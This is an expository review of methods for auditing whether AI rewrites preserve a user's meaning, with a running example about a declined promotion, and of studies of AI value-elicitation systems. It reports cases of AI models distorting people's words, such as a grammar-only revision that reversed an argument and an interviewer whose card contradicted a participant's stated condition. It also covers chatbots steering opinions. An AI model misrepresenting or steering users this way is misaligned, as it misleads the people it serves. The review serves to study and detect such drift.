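Two fractions summarise the third step. Retention is the share of the original claims that appear in the statement, even in general form. Support is the share of the statement's claims that have some basis in the original. A statement that only repeats one safe remark has full support but poor retention. If it includes everything the user said but adds three invented claims, retention is full and support is poor.

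### The promotion example, claim by claim

The user's message makes four claims.

| Original claim | What the statement has | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| I keep turning down the promotion | Nothing about refusing anything | Dropped |
| I'd miss Thursdays with my dad | "I value family" | Generalised |
| That may be noble | Nothing | Dropped |
| I may just be scared | Nothing | Dropped |

"I value family over career advancement" makes two claims. The Thursdays support the first, that the user values family. The second ranks family above career, which the user never did, so the system added it. Retention is therefore 1/4 and support is 1/2.

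Another auditor could reasonably get different numbers. If "over career advancement" counts as a trace of the refusals, retention rises to 2/4. If "family" is too far from "dad" to count, retention and support both fall to zero. "Because" could also count as a fifth claim, that the Thursdays are the reason for refusing. The fractions weight all claims equally, although the doubt was probably why the user wrote at all. The marked list is more useful to the user than either score, because it leads to a question such as "You weren't sure if this was noble or just scared, and the statement leaves that out. Should it?"

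Programs can do some of the matching. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), experts edited an AI's draft of a text on climate change, and a language model then matched sentences in the draft to sentences in the final version. The researchers checked the matches by hand and found no errors. Most of the AI's sentences had a counterpart in the final text, which roughly corresponds to retention. Most sentences in the longer final text had no counterpart in the draft, which roughly corresponds to support. But a sentence counted as retained even if the experts had changed it, so a match doesn't show that the meaning stayed the same. For example, "I might be scared" could be matched to "I'm scared", even though the uncertainty is gone.

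### Counting changed words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements, counted in characters or words, that turns one text into another. Word overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Both are easy to compute and explain, but they can rank rewrites in the wrong order. Here are four possible rewrites of the user's 22-word message.

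| Rewrite | Words edited | Word overlap | Retention | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I value family over career advancement." | 21 | 0.04 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "I keep turning down the promotion because I'd miss Thursdays with my dad." | 9 | 0.59 | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| "I keep turning down the promotion because I'd miss Thursdays with my dad, and I'm sure that's noble, not just scared." | 2 | 0.95 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
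| "I won't take the new job, since I'd lose my weekly visits to my father. Is that admirable, or am I afraid?" | 20 | 0.14 | 4/4 | 4/4 |

The rewrite that turns the user's doubt into certainty scores almost perfectly on both word measures, because it only deletes one "not" and replaces "or" with "not". The rewrite that keeps all four claims scores nearly as badly as the sentence about family. Word counts are therefore useful for checking verbatim quotations but not for judging whether a paraphrase is faithful.

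### Cosine similarity and the lost doubt

Developers often compare paraphrases with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that represent a text's meaning. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the list *a* as a vector, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

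The score would probably capture the similarity between "father" and "dad", which word overlap can't do. But it mostly reflects topic and can miss negation, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding that "may" be available for grants. The sentence scores 0.96 against a version with "may very well", and the score rises to 0.98 when one of the two sentences is negated.

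Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, found similar problems with a widely used embedding program. They compared three sentences with "Global warming is real." The sentence calling it a hoax had a similarity score of 0.81, higher than the one saying there is no doubt that it is real (0.78). A sentence saying there isn't enough evidence scored 0.72. A user's "I'm not sure that's noble" and a statement's "that's noble" also share a topic, so a statement that drops the user's doubt could easily pass a similarity check. The risk grows with the length of the message, because a single "not sure" makes up less of it.

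Truong and colleagues retrained the program on 248,000 sets of three sentences, after which the hoax sentence scored only 0.39. However, they trained it to treat a hedged sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", as a close match for "I will go to school", because they wanted it to separate hedging from outright denial. That is sensible for many purposes, but a dropped "probably" is one of the main changes a drift audit should catch, and a program that handles negation better could still miss it.

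An easy extra check is to look for words of doubt directly. Truong and colleagues used a list of 134 single words and 45 phrases that signal hedging. A system could use such a list to flag any statement that contains no hedge when the original has one. This would catch the missing "not sure" in the promotion example, but it would miss doubt expressed in other ways, as when a clearly undecided user writes "Ask me again in a year."

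### Entailment checks

An entailment checker assesses whether one sentence, if true, makes another true, makes it false, or does neither. A drift audit can use it in both directions, testing support by checking whether the original words make each claim in the statement true, and retention by checking whether the statement makes each original claim true.

This method suits the rewrite that says "I'm sure that's noble" better than similarity does, because being sure contradicts being unsure. It should also find that the original doesn't establish that family ranks above career, and that the statement about family doesn't establish any fear.

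A checker that accepts only what the user's words logically imply would reject most useful value statements. A user who says they miss Thursdays with their father has not implied that they value family, or even their father, since they might mainly miss the restaurant where they meet. Moving from an incident to a value always takes some interpretation. A system could therefore treat contradictions as errors to fix and unsupported claims as guesses to ask the user about.

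### Stance classifiers and the bias that AI edits introduce

A stance classifier estimates which side of an issue a text takes and how clearly. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored social media posts this way before and after AI edited them. For each topic, they averaged the scores of five classifiers built on different embedding programs, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. They then calculated the bias of each edit:

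β = y − x

Here x is the original post's score and y is the edited post's. If a post moves from 0.60 to 0.72, β is 0.12, a shift towards "in favour". Unlike a distance, β has a sign, which shows whether a model leans one way. Since shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, a developer should look at their size as well as their average.

The main analysis excluded edits that switched a post to the other side, since a user would be unlikely to publish those. The models' bias therefore appeared in edits that kept the writer's side, which a user is least likely to question. Including the excluded edits gave similar results.

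A stance classifier can only measure drift along a scale chosen in advance. In the promotion example, a classifier that scored texts from "career first" to "family first" would probably show that the statement had moved towards family. It could not detect the missing fear, because that scale doesn't measure fear.

Small biases can also add up. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated people on a real Twitter network responding to one another's posts, with AI editing the posts of 60% of them. In some simulations, average opinion in the network shifted 8.9 times as far as the AI's edits alone would have moved people's starting opinions. The result depends on assumptions about how people influence one another, and few people publish their value statements. But their simplest description of an AI's edits also shows what could happen to one person who asks for several rewrites:

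f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Each edit moves the opinion x towards ν, a point the model would leave unchanged, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. Suppose m is 0.8, ν is 0.7 and a user's text starts at 0.40. Three rewrites move it to 0.46, 0.51 and 0.55. A system that compares each version only with the one before, and raises an alarm at a change of 0.10, will never raise it, although the text has moved by 0.15. An audit should always compare the current version with the original words.

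### AI revisions of essays from 2021

All these measures need a baseline, since people also change their meaning when they revise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student got feedback from a human expert and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare the AI revisions with the students' own.

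The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in different directions on a map of the essays' embeddings. The models' revisions moved the essays farther and in much the same direction, into an area where none of the students' essays lay. The models also changed word choice more, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two texts and is zero when the frequencies are identical. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision. Models cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, whereas the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

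Claude Haiku changed one student's argument when told to revise only for grammar. The student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's version said that America was not ready "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. It also added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. A student checking only the grammar could easily miss all three changes.

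The averages for grammar-only revision are less alarming than that example. Without expert feedback, GPT-5 mini's grammar-only revisions moved the essays by an average of 0.05 on the map, compared with 0.24 for what the researchers call minimal edits. That label is misleading because the prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, so the 0.24 figure is weak evidence of what happens when someone asks a model to change as little as possible.

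By another embedding model's measure, adding expert feedback to the grammar-only instructions raised GPT-5 mini's average shift from 0.013 to 0.042 and Gemini's from 0.012 to 0.033. Some of the increase may have come from the models following the feedback, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Grammar-only instructions prevented most of the drift but not serious changes in individual essays, so averages are a poor guide to whether one person's meaning survived.

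In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a model. Neutral essays were 69% more common among people who had the model write much of the text than among those without AI. This comparison is weaker because people chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have relied on it more. Audits should still check for more than one kind of drift, since readers in Röttger and colleagues' study found AI-assisted opinions more extreme, whereas these essays more often took no side.

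### How core content can survive while meaning changes

Sourati and colleagues seem to contradict these findings, since they concluded that models keep a text's core content and mainly make writing styles more alike. In one of their studies, three models polished or rephrased 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific texts from before ChatGPT. The cosine similarity between original and rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Across their datasets and models, the variation in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%.

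The tasks explain part of the difference. Sourati and colleagues asked models to polish and rephrase text. The essay study also asked them to respond to criticism, expand an argument or finish an essay from its first paragraph, which should change the text more than polishing does. Sourati and colleagues also used earlier models, including GPT-3.5.

The measures also differ in what they capture. A cosine above 0.95 means that one embedding program places two texts close together. The essay study measured how far revisions moved compared with students' own revisions, and whether they moved in the same direction. Rewrites could all stay close to their originals and still shift in a common direction. Cosine is also poor at detecting negation and doubt, so the high scores don't show that every claim survived.

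Sourati and colleagues' own results suggest that AI rewriting changed more than style. They trained programs to predict writers' self-reported traits from their texts. After AI rewriting, the programs more often predicted that a writer had strong moral concerns (d = 0.61) and less often that they had high empathy, even though the writers' values hadn't changed. Rewriting could similarly make a statement about Thursdays sound more principled than the user meant.

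van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, provides the closest evidence to personal values because he studied 300 first-person stories, including recollections, oral histories and Reddit confessions. He asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite each one under three instructions. Average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. He takes this as confirmation that the rewrites changed form more than content.

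But the way people explained themselves changed too. When the models were asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, words such as "because" and "therefore" became less common (d = −0.47), while abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" (d = 0.58) and hindsight phrases such as "looking back" (d = 0.49) became more common. In a value statement, these changes alter the content. If "Because I'd miss Thursdays with my dad" becomes "I've come to a realization about what matters", the statement no longer includes the user's reason. It also suggests that the user has finished thinking, which the person in the promotion example has not.

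Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change across 13 features of style by 32%. It removed about three-quarters of the increase in abstract nouns, but causal words like "because" still became less frequent. A developer who uses such an instruction should therefore check that the user's reasons are still there. Counting causal words would be a useful first check, but people can give reasons without them, and a model can add a "because" that the user never meant.

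### Live similarity indicators

An audit at the end comes after the user has worked with the AI's wording, so some designers have tried showing similarity while people write. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first tested which measures detect an AI's influence. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The analytical task asked whether a character had been wise to wait twenty years for a friend, and the suggestion was a complete answer. The creative task was to rewrite the ending from the friend's point of view, and the suggestion was an outline.

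The researchers compared everyone's text with the AI's suggestion, including texts by people who hadn't seen it. This group is needed for comparison because any two answers about the same story will have something in common.

| Average similarity to the AI's suggestion | Had not seen it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Similarity of grammatical structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
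| Match in positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.642 | 0.676 |

Every measure except the cosine showed a statistically significant increase. Most of the effect came from the analytical task. This could mean that a complete answer influences people more than an outline does, or simply that analysis leaves less room for variety than storytelling. The researchers describe their tests as exploratory.

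They then built an editor with a sidebar of bars showing how closely a draft matched any AI text the writer had pasted in. They tested it only with four university students, who described their thoughts aloud as they wrote. One student noticed a bar jump after pasting in some AI text. Another tried to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". A third noticed they were using the AI's suggestion only a little and decided, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

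So the bars can get people's attention, but a study of four people with no comparison group can't show whether the bars reduce steering. The third student's remark suggests they might even encourage it. Someone who wants a lower bar can replace "family comes first" with "my relatives matter most", which lowers the word overlap but keeps the AI's idea. Welzel and Vincent warn against treating low similarity as a sign of good writing.

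Their editor also measures closeness to the AI's text, not to the person's own draft. In value elicitation, a user may move away from their draft by remembering something, without getting closer to the AI's text. They may also stay close to their draft while adding one phrase from the AI that changes its meaning. A live display for value statements would do better to mark the phrases that came from the AI and show the user's dropped claims, such as "just scared," in the margin, instead of a bar at 64%.

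### Choosing a threshold

No single similarity threshold works in every setting. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, a simpler program that counted sentences as matching when their cosine similarity was above about 0.6 to 0.7 gave results in line with the language model's. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, responses from people who had never seen the AI's answer had an average similarity of 0.64 to it. The same score can therefore indicate a match in one setting and no influence in another, depending on the embedding program, the length of the texts and how much of the similarity comes from their shared topic.

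People's own revisions provide a more meaningful threshold. A developer could ask several hundred people to write about a decision, then condense their own writing into a value statement the next day. The system would flag an AI's statement if it dropped or added more material than, say, nine in ten of these people did. The human task has to match the AI's, because turning 22 words into six always loses something. Comparing an AI's one-sentence statement with people's light corrections to a paragraph would make the AI look worse than it is.

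However, people's own revisions are an imperfect standard. The students in the essay study may have made small changes because rewriting is tiring, and someone seriously rethinking a decision might change far more. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* argues that an AI should aim for the text a person would have written themselves, given the time and effort. That is a sensible aim for an essay, but nobody can observe what a particular user would have written about their father after another month of thought.

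Some changes, such as a reversed claim, an omitted doubt, a new ranking or a missing reason, should trigger a question to the user whatever the overall score. A statement could keep nine out of ten claims and still misrepresent the user if the one it dropped was "but I don't think I believe any of this".

### Using a model to audit a model

Splitting texts into claims and matching them is slow, so developers will want a language model to do it. But the model that checks a text may have the same tendencies as the model that wrote it. A model that changes "dad" to "family" when it writes may also accept "family" as a fair version of "dad" when it checks. If it tends to drop hesitation, it may not list the hesitation as a claim, and the audit will show that every listed claim was kept, even though the hesitation was lost. Using a model from another company may help, but models from different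 companies often change texts in similar ways, as the essays and personal stories show.

Embeddings and stance classifiers don't avoid the problem, since they are also trained on people's texts and have blind spots. Exact rules are more reliable for the parts of the audit they can handle. For example, a text search can confirm that the model's evidence for each claim is a real quotation from the user. This prevents invented evidence, but the model can still quote "Thursdays with my dad" in support of "I value family over career advancement". A person has to judge whether the quotation is enough to support the claim.

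Developers can test the auditor, as they would test users, by planting known errors and counting how many it finds. People should also list the claims in a sample of messages without seeing the model's list. Their disagreements with each other would show how much the score depends on judgement. If two careful readers can't agree whether "over career advancement" retains the refusals, developers shouldn't trust a program's score to two decimal places.

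### Drift that the user wants

Even a perfect audit can't distinguish steering from a welcome clarification. Suppose a user ends a conversation with "I'm afraid of how little time I have left with my dad." It would score badly whether the user had discovered what they meant by "scared" or had been too touched by the AI's idea to question it.

An audit can use the record of which prompt came before each addition to give each added claim one of three labels: the user raised it, the user raised it after a question, or the AI worded it first. The labels can't settle whether a claim reflects the user's values, because people can be wrong about their values without any prompting and can recognise a truth in someone else's words. But the system can use the labels to choose which additions to ask about first, and when it asks, it can show the user the original message and the point where the wording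 changed.

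## Trials of systems built to elicit values

Three research teams have tested complete systems that use a language model to find out what people value or prefer. The first system interviews people and writes a short statement for them to approve. The second asks questions and predicts people's judgements from the answers. The third infers values from weeks of casual chat. Only the second team checked whether conversations with its system had shifted people's answers.

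### Values cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out to collect values that developers could use to train a model. They recruited a sample of 500 Americans that matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that someone might send to ChatGPT: one about a Christian girl considering an abortion, one about a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one asking what weapons the rioters used on January 6th. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, so they were advising a chatbot about strangers rather than making their own decisions.

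The system follows Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and may want one that suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something they cherish. A values card has a title, a one-line summary, and a list of these non-instrumental criteria, written as things the person pays attention to. "Honesty" can become several cards, because one person pays attention to how strong their evidence is and another to how a listener might misread them.

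GPT-4 conducted the interview in roughly this order:

1. It asks what ChatGPT should consider, and the person types an answer.
2. It asks what the person pays attention to when they choose by the value they are describing.
3. If they give a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If they are stuck, it can ask for a story from their own life, or about someone they admire.
4. It checks that the criteria matter to the person in themselves.
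5. A separate prompt writes the card, and the person can ask for changes.

The process typically took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants reached a card. Of all participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. People who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to say afterwards that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

Asking what lies behind a slogan could even undo some earlier steering, since people often borrow slogans from others. In the promotion example, asking "What do you pay attention to on those Thursdays?" would probably reveal more about the user's own life than asking "Is family important to you?"

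### What a values card leaves out

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one full interview, which shows how the format can affect a strong opinion. The participant began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul and feels pain, and that an abortion would be murder. When the interviewer asked for personal experience, the participant recalled thinking they were pregnant in college. They said they would have had an abortion then, but had since matured in their faith and were no longer pro-choice.

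When the participant described a change of mind about abortion, the interviewer restated it as valuing "the process of maturation and reflection". This complex reflection turned the change of mind into a liking for personal growth. Later the interviewer asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident in their decisions and more aligned with their values. The participant said yes and repeated both phrases, which the interviewer had introduced.

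The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. "Yes exactly," the participant replied. "As long as the person is a Christian." Encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own faith. The interviewer explained that the card would not guide conversations with everyone and asked again, and the participant said no. It then asked whether the card would fit if they considered only their own conversations with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," they wrote, and the interviewer thanked them for submitting their value. The transcript does not include a revised card with that condition.

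A drift audit would find that the card misstated the participant's view. The card generalised "what Jesus would want" to "religious beliefs" and dropped the claims about the soul, the pain and murder. It also added support for other religions, which the participant had rejected twice.

Some of this loss comes from the format. Klingefjord and colleagues treat a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, and the interviewer looks for a more personal value behind it. But "abortion is murder" is a claim about what is wrong for everyone, and a list of things to pay attention to cannot express that claim. They argue that many conflicts between values disappear once people get past slogans, which is a reasonable hope when the goal is one chatbot for people who disagree, but the approach is much less suited to someone who wants an accurate statement of their own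 convictions.

The format would also work poorly for the promotion example. A card about the user's father might list "moments when Dad and I lose track of time". "Just scared" would probably fail the check in the fourth step because fear is not something the user wants to cherish. The card would then omit half of what the user was asking about.

Many participants also shared a card, since about 485 people reached one but the final collection held only 85. When the system classified a new card as having the same meaning as an existing one, it showed the participant the existing card, written from someone else's interview. When asked later, 95% said their merged card represented them well. These people may have shared values, since the matching rules were strict, or the cards may have been general enough to suit almost anyone. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

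After submitting a card, participants read GPT-4 stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The prompts were designed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and say they don't yet know by how much. Among the religious cards, "Faith-anchored personal growth" won. It stresses individual conscience and differs greatly from the view the participant in the transcript started with.

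### Questions without a value statement

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called generative active task elicitation. A model asks a person questions, and a model then uses the transcript to predict what that person would decide in new cases. The person is never given a polished statement to accept or reject.

At each turn, the model receives the topic and the conversation so far, with instructions to ask the single most informative next question. The question must cover something new and be easy to answer. In one version the model asks open-ended questions, in another it asks yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asks about edge cases it invents, such as whether it is ethical for a starving person to steal a loaf of bread that would otherwise go to waste.

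The researchers preregistered their experiments with 388 people. Each person spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some answered the model's questions, while others wrote a paragraph unaided. For the articles, two further groups labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, such as 28 situations involving stolen bread. GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

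Open questions led to better predictions than unaided paragraphs for articles and email addresses, on a measure that rewards learning quickly. For stealing bread, the only topic close to personal values, the two methods did about equally well. With only 19 to 31 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The advantage was smaller in scores after the full five minutes, which suggests that questions mainly lead to similarly accurate predictions sooner.

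Predicting people's new judgements is a better test than asking whether they like a summary of their views, because a model can't pass it just by writing well. But the test can't detect steering. If the questions in the conversation changed someone's mind about theft, the model could read that conversation and correctly predict the changed view.

Li and colleagues therefore compared the judgements of people who had talked with the model to those of people who had written alone. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each case, and the researchers saw no sign of a shift. This check is useful but rough, since for the bread cases it compares only 30 writers with 91 people who answered questions. On a case that splits opinion evenly, chance could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points. A consistent push across many cases would be easier to spot, but pushes in opposite directions would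 cancel out.

### Discovery or steering

People who had talked with the model also rated how far it raised issues they hadn't considered, and these ratings were higher for stolen bread and email addresses than for articles. People who wrote alone overestimated how well their paragraphs covered the important issues. For stealing bread, they rated their coverage at 5.4 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. For articles, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9. Like the internship students listing their objectives, they left out things that they recognised as relevant when they saw them.

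Raising those issues could have helped people discover what they thought, or it could have steered them. The comparison of judgements gives some support to discovery. People who had written alone had not discussed any awkward cases with a model, but they judged much as the others did when the test cases raised considerations such as hunger or earlier theft. These considerations seem to have mattered to people once they were raised, whether by the model or by someone else. However, the researchers' test cases prompted both groups to think about them. Judging whether a hungry person may take bread is also easier than deciding how much influence one's father should have on one's career.

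A model can also steer by staying on one topic for too long. Li and colleagues gave the same prompts to Mixtral, an openly available model, including the instruction to "go for breadth rather than depth". When a participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about emergency preparedness, then disaster response, then shelters and water purification. More than ten turns later, the participant asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience in "post-apocalyptic scenarios".

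Mixtral nevertheless performed about as well as GPT-4 overall, so a good prediction score doesn't rule out this kind of fixation.

### Values inferred from casual chat

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had twenty people, with an average age of 23, chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 and told to act as a good friend. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each. The researchers asked no direct questions about values during the conversations they analysed. Participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire about 19 values, answering from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

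In a long interview, the researchers then took each person through the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, a set of displays showing what an AI had inferred about them. Participants first saw a map of topics from their chats, then four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. The AI had written one answer from the person's chats, one from their questionnaire, one from random values and one as the person's opposite. Finally, participants compared charts of their values and read the AI's answer to every questionnaire item, with its reasons.

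The AI's answers matched people's own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random from a six-point scale would land within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. On items about freedom to develop one's own ideas, the AI came within a point 74.6% of the time, probably because most people rate those items highly. It could barely tell who valued independent thought more than others, and scored only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

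The AI tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect this bias came from its training data. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots moved people in roughly the same direction. The conversations may be partly responsible for the AI's bias. Many participants were starting degrees or careers, and people who keep family customs may have no reason to mention them to a chatbot. Culture accounted for only 6.3% of the topics the AI extracted.

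### Evidence trails and participants' corrections

An evidence trail links each inference to the messages behind it. In the topic map, a participant could click on a topic and see the relevant chat excerpts and the AI's reasoning. This makes some errors easy to catch. The AI scored one man 2 for wanting to be wealthy, citing a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. He had given himself a 5 and asked, "Why is this related to wealth?" Another participant had rated caring for nature 6, but the AI gave it a 2 because it had not connected his talk of meditation with nature.

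A trail can mislead even when it quotes someone accurately. The AI gave one woman a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, with 95% stated confidence, and quoted her saying "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist." She had given herself a 3 and explained that she didn't care much what other people thought. The AI had confused embarrassment with concern for reputation. An AI could similarly quote "just scared" as proof that the user in the promotion example values security.

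Some participants changed their minds instead of correcting the AI. One man had answered 5 on wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the AI gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues consider this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The same man thought his chats revealed a wish to be rich that he had not admitted in the questionnaire. He may have learned something real about himself, or he may have been deferring to the AI again.

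The conversation can influence the evidence before anyone analyses it. The chatbot, Day, told one participant "you've lost touch with your own preferences". If someone replied to such a remark that they wanted to make more of their own decisions, a trail could quote that reply as evidence of self-direction. The trail should therefore also show the chatbot's preceding message.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This measures their opinion of the technology, not how accurately it described them. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the AI's chart, so at least eight of the convinced participants thought the questionnaire chart represented them better.

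### Which techniques the systems use

None of the three systems combines all five techniques, and the ones they do use are often partial.

| Technique | Klingefjord and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting first | Partly: people type an opening answer | No: the model asks first | Partly: people answer the questionnaire before seeing the AI's version |
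| Reflection | Yes, often complex | No | Partly: the displays quote people's messages |
| Contrasting formulations | No: people approve a single card | No: the system offers no statements | Yes: competing answers and charts |
| Avoiding loaded vocabulary | No: people vote on which value is "wiser" | No: the prompt bans jargon, not loaded words | No: Day passes judgement on people |
| Drift audit | No | No: it tests predictions instead | Partly: evidence trails and warnings about mismatches |

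A drift audit would help the values cards most, because their interviewer already collects a detailed account of the person's reasons and then condenses it. An audit would have flagged "only with fellow Christians" before the participant submitted the card.

### Completion and satisfaction

A 97% completion rate shows that people can finish an interview and reach a card, but it doesn't measure whether the card is right. It includes the participant whose condition was left off the card, and it would also include anyone who gave in after the third request for approval.

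Satisfaction ratings are also hard to interpret without knowing how people would rate a statement that has nothing to do with them. Yun and colleagues provide one of the few such baselines. Participants rated how much answers to personal questions sounded like them, on a scale up to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, answers based on random values 3.70, and answers written as their opposite 2.27. Some participants found the random answers agreeable enough to suit almost anyone. The system had therefore learned something about people, but any pleasant answer would have received a good part of its rating.

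Klingefjord and colleagues compared their values-card process with a platform on which people vote on one another's comments, and participants in their process gave higher ratings. That supports their process over the platform, but it can't show whether the interviewer steered anyone, because no group wrote a card unaided or talked to an interviewer that asked different questions.

The interviewer's own question strategies could be used to test for steering. The interviewer could begin by asking a random half of people for a story from their own life and the other half about someone they admire. If the two groups ended up with systematically different cards, the opening question would have caused the difference, even if both groups were satisfied with their cards. Each person could also rate their own card alongside a decoy from a stranger's interview, without knowing which was which.

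Organisations that deploy AI interviewers could run the same tests and publish the results with their prompts. They could also report how often a finished statement contains an idea the AI worded first, and how many people still accept their statement a month later. Outsiders would learn much less about steering from a completion rate or an average star rating.
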